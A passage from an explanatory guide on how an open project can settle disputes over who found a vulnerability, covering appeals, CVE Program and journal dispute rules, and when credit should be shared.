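5. Correct the public record visibly. Keep the earlier wording available, add the date and reason for the change, and send the correction to any database that copied the entry.
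6. Allow one appeal, within 30 days, to a different reviewer. Limit it to new evidence or a mistake in applying the rule, so that neither person can reopen the case indefinitely.

Suppose Ines's labmate complains that the project has named Ines as the finder. The labmate produces slides from the spring meeting, and Ines produces her hash from June. Ines admits that she saw the slides but shows that she adapted the trick to malware and measured its success. Since both sets of evidence are genuine, the reviewer can name the labmate as the finder of the trick and Ines as the reporter, with a note about her adaptation.

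### How the CVE programme and journals handle disputes

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow anyone to dispute whether a vulnerability exists, whether it should have a number, or what its record contains. The organisation that assigns the numbers should try to settle the dispute with the people involved before starting the formal process. A record that stays in dispute carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation, and programme members who display the record must show both.

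The CVE Program's earlier dispute policy (2022) required each party to give written reasons. The organisation responsible had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. Either side could then appeal through several levels to a final body. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, a newer version replaced this policy in July 2025, so the old deadlines don't show whether MITRE was late in the curl case. They are still a reasonable model for a project that wants to answer contributors promptly.

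The "disputed" tag is useful when the facts remain unclear. In an earlier case, Stenberg wanted MITRE to reject a curl record, but MITRE thought marking it as disputed would confuse the public less. The CVE Board has since discussed how to handle permanently disputed records. Some members suggested that a group with varied perspectives make a final decision, while others preferred to show readers both views. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found that disputed records are surprisingly rare, but noted that people may find the dispute process too much trouble.

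These rules give little help with disputes over who should be credited, beyond keeping credits out of a record's written description. A permanent "disputed" tag is also less suitable for these disputes, because it would leave both people under suspicion. A project should therefore try to decide who found what, and use the tag only if the appeal fails to settle the facts.

Medical journals mostly leave authorship disputes to others. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that authors decide among themselves who qualifies and that, if they can't agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate. Editors then don't have to judge what happened in a laboratory they have never visited. But an open project may have contributors from 50 countries, some with no institution, so it needs its own reviewer to settle disputes.

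### When to share credit

Shared credit is right when each person can show that they did the work before they could have seen the other's. It is also right when people made different contributions, as Preamble, Goodside and Willison did.

Splitting credit to settle a dispute is risky because it rewards people for making false claims. Suppose a project splits a $3,000 bounty whenever it can't tell which of two people is right. If someone makes ten false claims and reviewers catch eight, that person still earns $1,500 from each of the other two, and the honest finders lose $3,000 in total.

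If the second person had access to the first report and can't show any earlier work, the project should keep the original credit. It can explain that she hasn't shown she made the finding independently, without accusing her of stealing it, and reconsider if she finds new evidence in time for her appeal.
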